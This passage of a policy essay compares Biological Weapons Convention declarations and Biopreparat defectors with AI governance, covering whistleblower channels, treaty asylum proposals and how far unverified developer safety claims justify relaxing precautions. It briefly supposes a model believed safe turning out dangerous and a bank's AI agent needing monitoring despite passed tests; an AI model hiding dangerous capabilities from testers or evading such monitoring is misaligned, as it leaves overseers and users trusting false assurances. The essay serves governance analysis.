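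Insiders deserve more protection than they usually get, because the defectors Pasechnik and Alibek revealed more about Biopreparat than any declaration submitted under the convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, considers asylum for people who report violations by their own governments. It cites two American precedents, a 1949 law that allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

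Companies and governments can reasonably worry that whistleblower schemes would encourage employees to steal secrets or make false accusations. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose a narrow, non-public channel for reporting specific violations to a body with authority to investigate them. It would be harder to stop an employer from withholding information from its staff, as Biopreparat's managers did. Whoever receives a tip must also be able to act on it before the evidence disappears.

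No one should drop a precaution because of an unverified declaration. A state that was cheating would also file a clean return, so a clean return doesn't justify cancelling a vaccine order. Similarly, a bank that uses an AI agent shouldn't stop monitoring it just because the developer reports that it passed its safety tests, and a government shouldn't cut its own testing just because a rival has signed a pledge. The Convention's record contains no clear case of a return causing this mistake. But few people relied on the returns, whereas millions of people use AI models every day and have to decide how far to trust them.

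Developers should get lighter treatment for the parts of a declaration that an independent evaluator has confirmed, in proportion to how much the tests can detect. Otherwise, careful developers might object that they get nothing for their effort. An unchecked declaration can't justify fewer precautions, but it can justify more if it admits a danger, because a developer has little reason to invent a danger in its own product, except perhaps to make the product sound powerful.

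Some precautions are useful whether or not the declarations are true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing for cyberattacks, which could limit the damage from a dangerous model that everyone had believed was safe. It also says there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI.
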